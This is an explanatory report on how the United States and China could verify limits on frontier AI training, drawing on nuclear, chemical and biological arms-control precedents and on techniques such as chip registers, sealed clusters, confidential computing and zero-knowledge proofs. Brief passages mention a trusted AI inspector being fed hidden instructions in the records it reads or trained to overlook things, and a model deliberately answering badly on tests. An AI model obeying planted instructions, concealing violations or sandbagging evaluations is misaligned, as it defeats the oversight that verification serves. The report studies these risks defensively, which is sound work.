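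*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, considers how the United States and China could turn AI governance goals into specific claims that each country can check. It distinguishes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification and treats the three as complementary. Baker and colleagues sort methods by where the evidence comes from and look for several complete layers. Shih and colleagues focus more on what the two countries would accept, including research on verification that both sides can trust. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more testing, as well as discussion with public authorities and industry.

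### Finding chips that nobody declared

Even perfect checks at State A's declared site would not reveal a second, undeclared one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) groups ten methods by the access they need. Satellites and other national technical means need little or no help from the suspected state, inspections need its permission, and some methods need rules about the hardware. A state with something to hide can refuse inspections, though other states may find that suspicious.

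Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory, as MIRI's draft does, instead of searching for secret buildings. Inspectors would enter each finished chip in a register. Owners would report every sale, move and disposal, and inspectors would compare the totals. For example, if factories had produced two million chips, owners declared 1,960,000, and records confirmed that 25,000 had been destroyed, then 15,000 would be missing. If those were H100s, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two days.

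Checking totals alone would not reveal that an owner had declared chips it no longer had, so inspectors could also pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them. If 2,000 of the two million registered chips were missing, checking 3,000 would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Random checks would not find chips that were never registered, so inspectors would also have to monitor the factories that make them.

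Inspecting what leaves a building has a Cold War precedent. American inspectors spent about two decades outside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory, scanning containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while their counterparts did the same in Utah. Chips are much easier to carry out of a building than missiles, so inspectors would have to check far more packages, but a few stolen chips are of little use for a large training run.

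Chips sold before an agreement are the largest gap in verification. Even the number shipped in a single year is uncertain. One estimate put Nvidia's H100 shipments in 2024 at between 1.5 and two million. Sales records could locate many of the chips already sold, particularly those in large commercial data centres. Smuggled chips and chips that have passed through several owners would be much harder to trace.

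Electricity use and satellite images can help find large sites. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including the rest of the server and the cooling. A hundred thousand of them would use about 150 megawatts, which requires large electrical connections and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and infrared images may show the waste heat. A thousand chips would use 1.5 megawatts, no more than many factories, and the 16 chips that MIRI would allow without monitoring would use about 24 kilowatts. Satellites are therefore poor at finding sites just above MIRI's limit.

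A state could also disguise a large data centre. That would cost money and involve builders, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so sales records for those components may reveal a project that satellites missed. Auditors could also look for spending that has no obvious purpose.

Whistleblowers could report a site that left no other trace. If 200 people know about a secret data centre, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 87%. With 20 people, it is 18%. Fear of punishment would affect everyone at once, so the true chances would probably be lower in a state that watches its employees closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors and stay for the same length of time,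 so that their employer cannot tell who reported something. Rewards could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

National intelligence agencies can look for violations without the suspected state's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned from them of nuclear violations. Smaller countries might reasonably rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency that finds a violation may refuse to show its evidence for fear of exposing a source, and other governments may not believe it without that evidence.

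### What nuclear inspections suggest

Nuclear inspectors have already faced the problem of undeclared sites. In its early decades, the IAEA concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to developing a nuclear weapon despite inspections, which persuaded governments to give inspectors much greater powers.

Baker's 2023 study found no known major failures in the strongest inspection systems for nuclear non-proliferation, limits on missiles and warheads, and nuclear tests. That record is encouraging, but only a few states seriously tried to cheat these systems, and the record excludes any violations that remain undiscovered. Uranium and plutonium are also easier to detect than chips because they are rare and emit radiation.

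Baker concluded that verifying AI agreements could become about as difficult as verifying nuclear ones, provided that governments and researchers prepared in two ways. They would have to develop secure, affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private information. They would also have to set up an incomplete inspection system early and give inspectors the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments wanted them to. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all had weaker predecessors. For example, the IAEA started with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

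The inspection technology now looks harder to develop than it did in 2023. Baker's study assumed that inspectors could use mechanisms built into the chips. Two years later, he and his colleagues judged that the security features in current and next-generation chips were unlikely to be robust, and turned much of their attention to separate devices. This strengthens the case for an early, incomplete system, which could begin with people and simple equipment while engineers worked on the rest.

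### What exists in late 2026

Researchers have classified methods faster than they have tested them. The list of ten methods from 2024 was followed by Baker and colleagues' list of more than 20 in 2025 and by another taxonomy, in *How to Catch a GPU*, in July 2026. The table roughly summarizes the available methods.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips, seals and cameras | Ordinary equipment and long experience at nuclear sites | Permission to enter AI data centres |
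| Hashes of records | Standard software | Agreement on what to record |
| Reruns | Limited experiments | Trusted computers, and tests against determined cheats |
| Network taps | Designs on paper | A complete device that rivals have tested |
| Power sensors | Recordings from H200 chips | Evidence that they work against a deceptive state |
| Security features in chips | Commercial products and a small British pilot | Protection against a hostile state, and use across thousands of chips |
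| Chip register and factory checks | Companies' own sales records | An international register, and a history for older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Programmes in finance and other fields | Protection for employees in the states being monitored |
| Satellites and intelligence | National agencies | A reliable way to find small sites |

The British pilot, conducted with the company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, used security features in chips to test an AI model confidentially. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why this is far from monitoring a large training run. Its April survey found that these features did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, and the largest training runs use thousands.

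The network taps are at an earlier stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), presented at a leading machine learning conference in Seoul, gives a schematic design for a device that would monitor all data entering and leaving a cluster. The design does not cover finding undeclared chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on processor for existing chips in less than two years, but they expected most other methods to take years of research.

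Funding has been small compared with the billions of dollars the industry spends on chips. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for secure add-on devices in 2024, and expected another $2 million to $10 million after an announcement in 2025. They recommend running pilot projects, then having expert teams try to break the equipment, before anyone mass-produces it.

Engineers also need to know what to verify. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building verification tools but needs companies and governments to tell it which claims matter most. Some tools can check several rules, while others suit only one. Negotiators could help by choosing a first claim to verify before they agree on a treaty, for example that a particular data centre is running only a model that has passed agreed tests.

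## Negotiating checks that protect trade secrets and state secrets

An inspector who confirms that a data centre is keeping to a limit on training may also learn things unrelated to the limit. The table lists the main secrets at risk and who would suffer if an inspector passed them on.

| Secret | Who is harmed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and possibly the public | A competitor gets the finished product for nothing, and a criminal can strip out its safeguards |
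| Algorithms | The developer and its country | A rival can train equally good models with fewer chips |
| Training data | The developer, and people whose records are in the data | Competitors copy an expensive collection, and private details escape |
| Customer data | People and businesses that use the model | Prompts can contain medical questions, contracts or unreleased products |
| Security weaknesses | The developer and everyone who relies on it | A spy learns how to break in later |
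| Military uses | The host state and its allies | An enemy learns what the armed forces use AI for and which sites to attack |

These parties want different things from a negotiation. A developer may fear domestic competitors as much as foreign ones, a defence ministry cares mostly about the last row of the table, and customers are not represented in the talks. Even routine figures can be valuable to a competitor. If a competitor learns from a log that 100,000 H100s worked on one training job for 60 days, it can work out that the next model used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps months before the model's release.

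### The trade-off between transparency and security

Two states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even when both would save money by doing so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that a state could end the other's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere, but refuses because the inspectors would also learn how to defeat it. They therefore find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, incomplete.

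In their model, a deal has to meet two requirements. Inspectors must see enough to make cheating unattractive, and they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating is unattractive when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects the effort, and k is the cost of the effort. G is what the cheater gains from success, compared with being caught and punished. S is the benefit the deal creates, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance and withdraw if it discovers cheating.

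With invented values of λ = 0.2, k = 2, S = 20 and G = 60, the condition becomes 4 + 16τ ≥ 10, so inspectors need at least a 38% chance of detecting the effort. If success is worth 80 instead of 60, they need 63%. If any inspection with a detection chance above 50% would expose too many secrets, the states can make the first deal but not the second, although both states would gain from either. A government that expects AI to bring a decisive advantage places a higher value on success, so a rival will demand more intrusive checks from it.

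The severity of the trade-off depends on what the deal limits and what else is nearby. Inspectors have to look harder for things that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and they learn more at a site that holds other secrets. AI chips are fairly easy to count, but a forbidden training run resembles a permitted one and may share a building with customers' data. Coe and Vaynman expect fewer risks at sites that belong to civilian companies and play no part in national security. AI data centres would then carry fewer risks, but some of the companies that own them now work for the military.

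A state with no forbidden weapons may still keep inspectors out for fear of exposing other secrets. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt. A company that refuses AI inspectors might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run, a military contract or just poor security. States may also want to hide weakness, as in 1932, when the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen.

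Coe and Vaynman studied only Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War, so their findings don't establish how often the trade-off decides the outcome elsewhere. But the arms races in those three settings account for almost 40% of all the world's arming over two centuries, so the trade-off is at least an important obstacle.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed intrusive inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing anything about the design of the others. Soviet leaders also changed their minds, concluding that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting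 military strength. AI companies' claims that they need secrecy may deserve the same scrutiny.

An outside monitor that reported only whether a state was complying would in theory remove the trade-off, but each side may suspect the monitor of bias or expect the other side's spies to infiltrate it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that the host also needs proof of what a monitoring device can collect. Inspectors may therefore have to explain how their device works, which could help a cheater fool it.

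### How the chemical treaty won over industry

Ballpoint pen ink contains a solvent, thiodiglycol, that a chemist can turn into mustard gas in one step. A ban on chemical weapons therefore had to cover ordinary factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1993, made tens of thousands of commercial plants subject to inspection.

American chemical companies lobbied successfully against the 1925 ban on using poison gas. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, explains why they later changed sides. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange in the Vietnam War convinced them that military work damaged their reputation. In 1978 their main trade association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began to support a ban. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, wanted to help write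 the treaty rather than have one imposed on it, and hoped for good publicity.

A conference in Canberra in 1989 brought diplomats together with companies that had about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry group then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. In 1991 the trade associations asked for wider coverage, with random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients, so that all countries would share the burden. The US government first favoured the idea but then cut it back because it would have opened sensitive military sites to inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that military and intelligence secrets were a much greater problem than trade secrets, though negotiators often talked about trade secrets.

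*Managed access* means inspection rules that let the host shield sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. When another state demands an inspection under the treaty, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and remove papers. It may ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals, so that the results don't reveal what else the samples contain. The host must then make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid did not violate the treaty.

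*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes a simpler version in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Inspectors looking for tanks and aircraft could not insist on opening a container less than two metres wide, high or long, because the weapons would not fit. The host only had to declare whether it held anything the treaty limited.

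Routine visits to chemical plants also have fixed limits. At plants that handle the more worrying commercial chemicals, inspectors give 48 hours' notice and stay no more than 96 hours. Most other plants get five days' notice, and visits last at most a day. No commercial plant receives more than two routine inspections a year. Companies that handle the more worrying chemicals can agree in advance on what inspectors will see.

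Confidentiality rules cover what happens to information after a visit. The draft that Greco studied divided this information into four classes: information for the public, for member states, for the inspection agency alone, and information that could never leave the plant. The agency's employees would sign secrecy agreements that still applied after they left. But the draft let the state, not the company, decide what was confidential, and excused the agency from responsibility for leaks by its staff. American companies wanted their own government to pay for any losses. The final rules form an annex that, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, is as binding as the treaty.

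Governments tried out inspections before they finished the treaty. Britain held four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning its secrets, even where it stored nuclear weapons. Reports from several countries found that hosts and inspectors settled confidentiality problems faster when they treated the visit as a joint task. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that companies could manage the risk of spying if they prepared, and that inspections might add little to that risk because spies had so many other ways to get secrets.

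Getting consent to inspections still meant accepting limits on them. The 1998 US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad. In the treaty's first 25 years, no state used its right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another. Greco had warned that too much secrecy could also be a danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency protected secrets so strictly that governments were asking it to tell the public more.

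### Why the biological protocol failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification provisions. When the U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* noted this, the American administration was working with other states to add some, drawing on the chemical treaty. Negotiations on a protocol began in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chair had a draft of about 200 pages, under which states would declare certain laboratories and factories and accept visits to them.

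In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the protocol. He told the negotiators that it would neither make compliance easier to verify nor deter states that wanted biological weapons, and that it would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The other states did not go on without the United States, and the talks collapsed.

Negotiators working on checks for biological weapons had a harder technical problem than those working on chemical weapons. A militarily useful stock of poison gas weighs tonnes, but a single vial of microbes can matter because microbes multiply. A factory can also clean its tanks before a visit. Sampling puts trade secrets at greater risk too, because a drug company's engineered microbe may be its product, and someone who takes a swab might be able to grow it. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine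 visits, and the US government had secret research on biological defence to protect.

The new administration was also sceptical of arms control in general, so business secrets were probably not decisive. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the protocol met neither requirement, because inspectors would miss most cheating and still expose secrets. Better confidentiality rules would have addressed only the second problem.

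| | Chemicals | Microbes | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a serious violation needs | Usually tonnes of material | A vial that its owner can multiply | Thousands of chips to train a model, but only one copy of the weights to run it |
| What a sample can give away | Little, if the laboratory looks only for listed chemicals | Possibly the product itself | The whole product, if it includes the weights |
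| Industry's attitude | Support, in return for a hand in the rules | American drug companies opposed routine visits | Some companies accept outside evaluators, but none has admitted a rival state's inspectors |

An agreement about chips would therefore resemble the treaty that succeeded, while one that required inspectors to handle model weights would resemble the one that failed. Chemical companies also had almost nothing to lose from a ban on chemical weapons. A limit on training would restrict AI companies' main business, so their consent will be harder to win even if inspectors keep their secrets.

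### Machines that answer yes or no

An inspector could confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how the warhead was built. An *information barrier* is a sealed computer between the detector and the inspector. It compares the measurement with agreed limits, turns on a green or red light, and erases the data. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices that would check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount.

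The host fears that such a box hides a transmitter, and the inspector fears that its green light will come on whatever it measures. The two sides can build ten identical boxes and let the inspector pick one at random to use, then take the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one of the ten, the inspector has a 90% chance of finding it. The box that measures the warhead stays with the host because it might still hold secret data.

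*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* also mentions a zero-knowledge method for confirming that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics. The physicist Alexander Glaser and two colleagues published a design for checking warheads this way in 2014. If neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300, 700 and 500 counts to three detectors, the host secretly loads the detectors beforehand with 700, 300 and 500. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape. A fake produces uneven totals. To stop the host from loading the detectors to suit a fake, the inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on the suspect item and which to use on a warhead already known to be genuine.

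No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to count warheads, and AI would be a less stable object to measure. Plutonium's properties stay the same, but AI developers constantly change their code and chips, so a sealed box that can identify today's training runs may not identify next year's.

### Redacted logs and a sealed cluster

Four techniques could do for AI what the barrier does for warheads. They differ in what they prove and whom the two sides must trust.

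| Technique | What it proves | What still leaks | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted logs | Nobody has changed the disclosed entries since the owner hashed them | The size, number and timing of jobs | The computer that wrote the log |
| Sealed cluster | The declared code and data give the declared result | The answers, and possibly stray radio or power signals | Every chip in the cluster, and the guards |
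| Confidential computing | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | Timing, and whatever the software reports | The chip's designer and manufacturer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A calculation on hidden numbers gave a stated result | The result, and the structure of the calculation | The mathematics, and each side's own software |

To redact a log, a developer adds a long random number to each field of each entry, then hashes each field separately. The random numbers prevent outsiders from guessing short entries. The developer can then disclose that a job used 4,000 chip-hours, along with the random number for that field, and keep the model's name hidden. Inspectors check the disclosed field against the hash they already hold, which shows that it is unchanged but not that it was true. Hashing takes very little computation. One processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte a second, so hashing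 the 140-gigabyte weights of a medium-sized model takes about two minutes.

To check whether the entries are true, the two states would have to rerun some of the work on computers that neither side could have rigged. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls such a trusted facility "a tall order". The states could buy chips from ordinary stock, dismantle a random sample, and put the rest in a shielded room with guards and locks from both sides. The developer would bring in encrypted records. A program that both sides had read would check the records and print one answer. Both sides would watch the drives being crushed.

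The answers to inspectors' questions can reveal secrets. Ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to narrow a secret number, such as a training setting, to 1/1,024 of its possible range. The parties would therefore have to fix the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors may ask them. A thousand H100s for the cluster would cost about $30 million, not including the building, power and guards.

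Some questions are too vague for a fixed program to answer, such as whether a piece of code looks like weapons research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine secret material and report only its conclusion. This depends on progress that is not guaranteed. Each side would need to know that the other had not trained the system to overlook certain things, and a cheater might hide instructions to the system in the records it examines.

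### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses a chip that encrypts data on the way in and out and prevents the chip's owner from reading the data being processed. The chip also signs a short statement, an *attestation*, that identifies the software it is running. An inspector in another country can check the signature and compare the software's hash with the approved one. To test a model, the developer would supply the weights and the inspectors would supply the questions, and neither would see the other's input.

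Companies normally use this technology to protect their data in somebody else's data centre, and they assume that the owner will not attack the chips with laboratory tools. That assumption is unsafe in an inspection, where the owner is the party under suspicion. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors. It requires physical access, which a state would have to its own chips. A state with such a key could sign false attestations. Guards and tamper-proof cabinets would make that harder, but would bring back some of the physical intrusion the technology was supposed to replace.

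On a single H100, the protection usually slows a language model by less than 10%. There is no comparable figure for large training runs, which the protection cannot yet handle.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, you could prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. Someone who couldn't tell the balls apart would guess right half the time, and would get 20 answers in a row right only about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

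Proofs about AI models use polynomials instead of balls. The developer turns the numbers in a calculation into a polynomial, and the inspector tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials agree at very few points. For example, x² and 3x − 2 are equal only when x is 1 or 2. An inspector who picks x at random from a million values has at most a two-in-a-million chance of mistaking one for the other, and real systems choose from far more values. Testing one point also takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

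The developer's side of the work takes much more computation. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, including Kaizen, which proves each step of training. Kaizen needed 882 seconds per step for an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, a run of 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years to prove, and leading language models have thousands of times as many weights.

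Developers can reduce the computation a proof requires by proving less. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only the training of a small add-on to a model, leaving the original weights unchanged. Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove, or 31.2 seconds with an add-on twice the size, so 10,000 steps would take two to four days. A laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second. The method might suit a rule on modifying finished models, but not one on training new ones.

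Liang and colleagues prove a model's test score rather than how it was trained. The inspectors choose a measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the model's weights with a code that works much like a hash. The inspectors reveal their test texts only after this commitment, so the developer cannot swap in a better-behaved model after seeing them. The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the stated score.

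For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, producing a proof for one text of 512 tokens (a few hundred words) took 41 to 59 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. For a model with 13 billion weights, still much smaller than leading models, it took 131 seconds, so a thousand such texts would take about 36 hours. Checking a proof took less than half a second. The researchers calculated these times by adding separate measurements on artificial data and did not time a complete proof.

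The proof hides the weights, but the model's architecture is public. The developer also sees the test texts, which is a problem if the inspectors are asking about biological weapons and want to keep their questions secret. The design depends on the auditor reporting the result honestly, which a rival state might not do. Other governments could check the same proof, which would make a false accusation hard to sustain.

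A larger problem for arms control is that a score does not show how much compute was used to train the model. Models trained with 10²³ and 10²⁶ FLOP could both produce valid proofs. The proof also does not show that the developer has committed the model it really uses, or that the model did not answer badly on purpose. Liang and colleagues warn against reading such a certificate as a general guarantee of safety. For a limit on training, the sealed cluster is a better prospect for the next few years, although it requires trust in hardware and guards that a mathematical proof would not.

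### A worked negotiation

An imaginary case shows how negotiators could combine these tools. A developer in State A runs a data centre with 10,000 H100s, and States A and B have agreed that no training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP. State B's inspectors first ask for the logs, code and weights. The developer refuses because the logs alone would reveal the size of its next model. State A's defence ministry, which rents some of the chips, also refuses.

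The three parties replace the demand with one question. Every week, the inspectors will ask whether any training run at the site in the past 30 days could have exceeded the limit.

They then work out the least information that answers it. Even in its faster, less precise number format, an H100 performs at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so a forbidden run needs at least 139,000 chip-hours. The inspectors therefore need to know only that no training job, or chain of jobs continuing the same model, used that many chip-hours, and that the chip-hours without a reliable explanation total fewer than 139,000. They do not have to know what any job was for or how efficiently it ran.

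The developer's records account for 7.1 million of the site's 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, mostly as answering customers' questions, and leave 100,000 unexplained. In the sealed cluster, an agreed program adds up the hours, looks for training jobs that continue one another, and reruns random samples of the declared work. If 300 samples all match, the inspectors can be 95% sure that less than 1% of the declared hours are false. But 1% is 71,000 chip-hours, which brings the total with the unexplained hours to 171,000, enough for a forbidden run. State B asks for 600 samples. If they all match, the possible false hours fall to 35,500 and the total to 135,500, just below what a forbidden run needs. The extra samples use more of the developer's computing time but reveal no secrets, because the program still prints a single word.

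The defence ministry asks for its chips to be exempt. State B objects that 200 exempt chips would supply 144,000 chip-hours in 30 days, enough in theory for a forbidden run. The ministry can let the program check its records too, or accept data links so slow that its chips cannot usefully train a large model together. If it rejects both, the parties have no deal, even if they have protected the developer well.

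The program can print "no", "yes" or "unresolved". The governments of State A and State B receive only this word, which also reassures the developer's customers. After an "unresolved", the developer has 24 hours to find a missing record or repeat a failed sample. The deadline is short because a site this size could finish a forbidden run in about three days. Engineers from both sides may then read the disputed entry in the sealed room but may not take anything out, as with the strictest class of information in the chemical treaty's draft. If they still disagree, an expert whom both sides chose in advance reads the entry and reports only whether it explains the missing hours. If the developer refuses this too, the answer stays "unresolved" and the two governments must decide how to interpret it.

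The developer also needs a remedy if it believes an inspector has stolen something. Both sides then lock the cluster and examine it together. The weekly checks continue on a spare cluster so that a complaint cannot stop them. State A compensates the developer if the complaint proves correct.

A cheater could still get around this agreement by combining unexplained chip-hours across sites or months. Ten such sites, each with 135,500 chip-hours that inspectors could not vouch for, would together have nearly ten times what a forbidden run needs, and a single site could spread a run over several months. To prevent this, the states would have to cap a whole country's unexplained chip-hours over a year, and every site would then have to account for its chips far more exactly.

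## Testing the checks, choosing inspectors and judging suspected breaches

Weekly checks that print a single word are still only proposals. Governments can try out an inspection system before they depend on it, as they did for nuclear tests. They must also decide who will carry out the checks and what to do when one indicates a possible breach.

### Rehearsing the nuclear test ban

In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share earthquake records to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group held its first technical test in 1984. According to Console's *The GSE Story*, the participants exchanged mainly summary readings, not full recordings.

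The second test ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and collected data for 42 days in a row from 60 stations in 34 countries. National centres sent readings and recordings to experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Each of the four worked out where and when seismic events had occurred, and they then reconciled their lists in a final bulletin.

Most of the network worked, but the experts' report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) lists many faults. About 20% of the 65,000 detections arrived after the deadline, and analysts could not match more than half of them to any event. All four centres had found only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins. Half the stations were in or near Europe, so the network picked up many small quarry blasts there but had little coverage of Africa and South America. The experts had not yet studied how to tell an explosion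 from an earthquake, which a test ban would depend on.

Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug (1996) explain in *Norway's NDC* that the experts decided in 1993 to hold a third test, partly to supply information to the test ban negotiations that began in January 1994. Under the negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, diplomats had to take the group's work into account. The third test used one data centre instead of four. Ringdal (1996) reports that its first year showed that the centre could work with about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones.

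States concluded the test ban treaty in 1996, while the third trial was still running. The trial ended on 20 February 2000, when the treaty organisation's data centre in Vienna took over. By then, North and Stead report, the trial centre had collected data from more than 200 facilities, some of which recorded sound in the sea and air or sampled for radioactive particles. The treaty's monitoring network operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

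The experts therefore found many of the faults before any government had to act on the results, but the work took about two decades. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI needs much shorter cycles of testing and revision, which could begin as unofficial exercises or separate national ones.

### Measuring each other's explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion that large, but in the 1980s the two governments disagreed about how accurately those stations could measure its yield, the energy it released.

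van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain why. American analysts estimated yields from the strength of seismic waves, using a formula based on explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock beneath Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size looks bigger where the rock is cooler. In 1965 the United States announced a yield of 80 kilotons for a test in Alaska, but the formula gave 300. Soviet tests in Kazakhstan needed a similar correction, and its size was uncertain.

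The US government called Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests "likely". *Test ban compliance*, published in the journal Science, described remote seismic methods as too inaccurate for effective verification. Van der Vink and Paine disagree. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but all were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded it.

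The United States proposed a method called CORRTEX, which measures the shock wave in the ground close to the explosion. The wave's initial speed rises with the yield. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, notes that such methods are more intrusive than seismic ones because the rival's scientists have to work at the test site.

In the spring of 1988, scientists tried an unofficial version of such cooperation. They set off a ton of explosive in each of ten holes in the Nevada desert and recorded the waves on more than 150 instruments, including several that Soviet scientists had brought. The organisers told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success*) that this was the first test of its kind to let Soviet scientists use their own equipment.

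The official experiment followed that summer, under an agreement the two governments had signed in May. Each side measured one of the other's nuclear explosions, in Nevada on 17 August and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* includes the agreement and photographs of the teams. An anonymous website, nebulous.cloud, gives the Nevada yield as 140 kilotons, just under the limit.

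The experiment showed that each side could admit the other's scientists and instruments to a nuclear test. Negotiators then completed detailed verification rules, and the US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990. By then the two countries had carried out about 500 explosions under a treaty that neither had ratified.

But the experiment did not settle whether to limit testing further. When the Bush administration sent the treaty to the Senate, it said that further limits would have to wait until after an undefined period of implementation. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the main obstacle had been unwillingness to stop testing, not poor verification. The experiment measured only announced explosions at known sites, so it provided no evidence about finding secret ones.

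### What a trial at one data centre would measure

An equivalent AI trial could use a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips, divided into ten clusters. A referee would secretly tell the host's engineers when to run forbidden training and on which clusters, sometimes choosing several on the same day. The engineers would disguise this training as well as they could. The rest of the time, the clusters would do only the work the host declared. Two teams of inspectors from rival states would receive the same data and judge each cluster every day, without consulting each other.

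The table gives possible standards for the trial. The figures are illustrative, and the parties would have to agree on real ones before the trial, because otherwise either could change the standard after seeing the results.

| What the trial measures | How | When it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 46 hidden training runs, each on one cluster for a day | A team misses more than one |
| False alarms | 300 honest days, counted across the clusters | A team raises any false alarm |
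| Speed | Time from the start of a hidden run to the alarm | More than 24 hours |
| Agreement | The two teams' separate verdicts | They differ in more than 5% of cases |
| Secrecy | Outside experts try to work out a chosen secret from everything the inspectors received | They guess better than experts without that data |
| Burden | Computing time lost to the checks | More than 5% |

A method that caught only 90% of breaches would have about a 5% chance of missing at most one of 46. A method that raised false alarms on 1% of honest days would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 300 such days. Meeting both standards would therefore be good evidence that a team's method catches more than 90% of breaches and raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest days. The ten clusters would supply the 346 days of data in about five weeks, but clusters that share software might all fail in the same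 way.

The alarm has to come within a day because the whole site could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. The secrecy test follows Daley's idea of *filterability*, which means that inspectors can learn whether the host is complying, and nothing else. He would also let the host check what inspectors had collected and kept, and would test what inspectors could learn by asking repeatedly or combining the answers with other data.

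The 1991 seismic test would have failed by standards like these, because so many reports were late and the four data centres disagreed so often. Its organisers changed the design and tried again. One failed AI trial should lead to the same response, and only repeated failures would be a reason to consider abandoning the method.

Even a successful trial would not show that inspectors could find an undeclared data centre, and a company's engineers might be worse at hiding a training run than a state with years to prepare. Daley therefore wants testers to agree in advance on what kind of cheat they are trying to catch, disclose who funds them and have others repeat the work. A panel that both sides trust could examine the most sensitive ways of cheating without publishing instructions for them.

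### Phasing in the obligations

States could begin with duties that need little verification and add stricter ones as the trials succeed. An appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes one such path in six stages. MIRI calls this path a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation.

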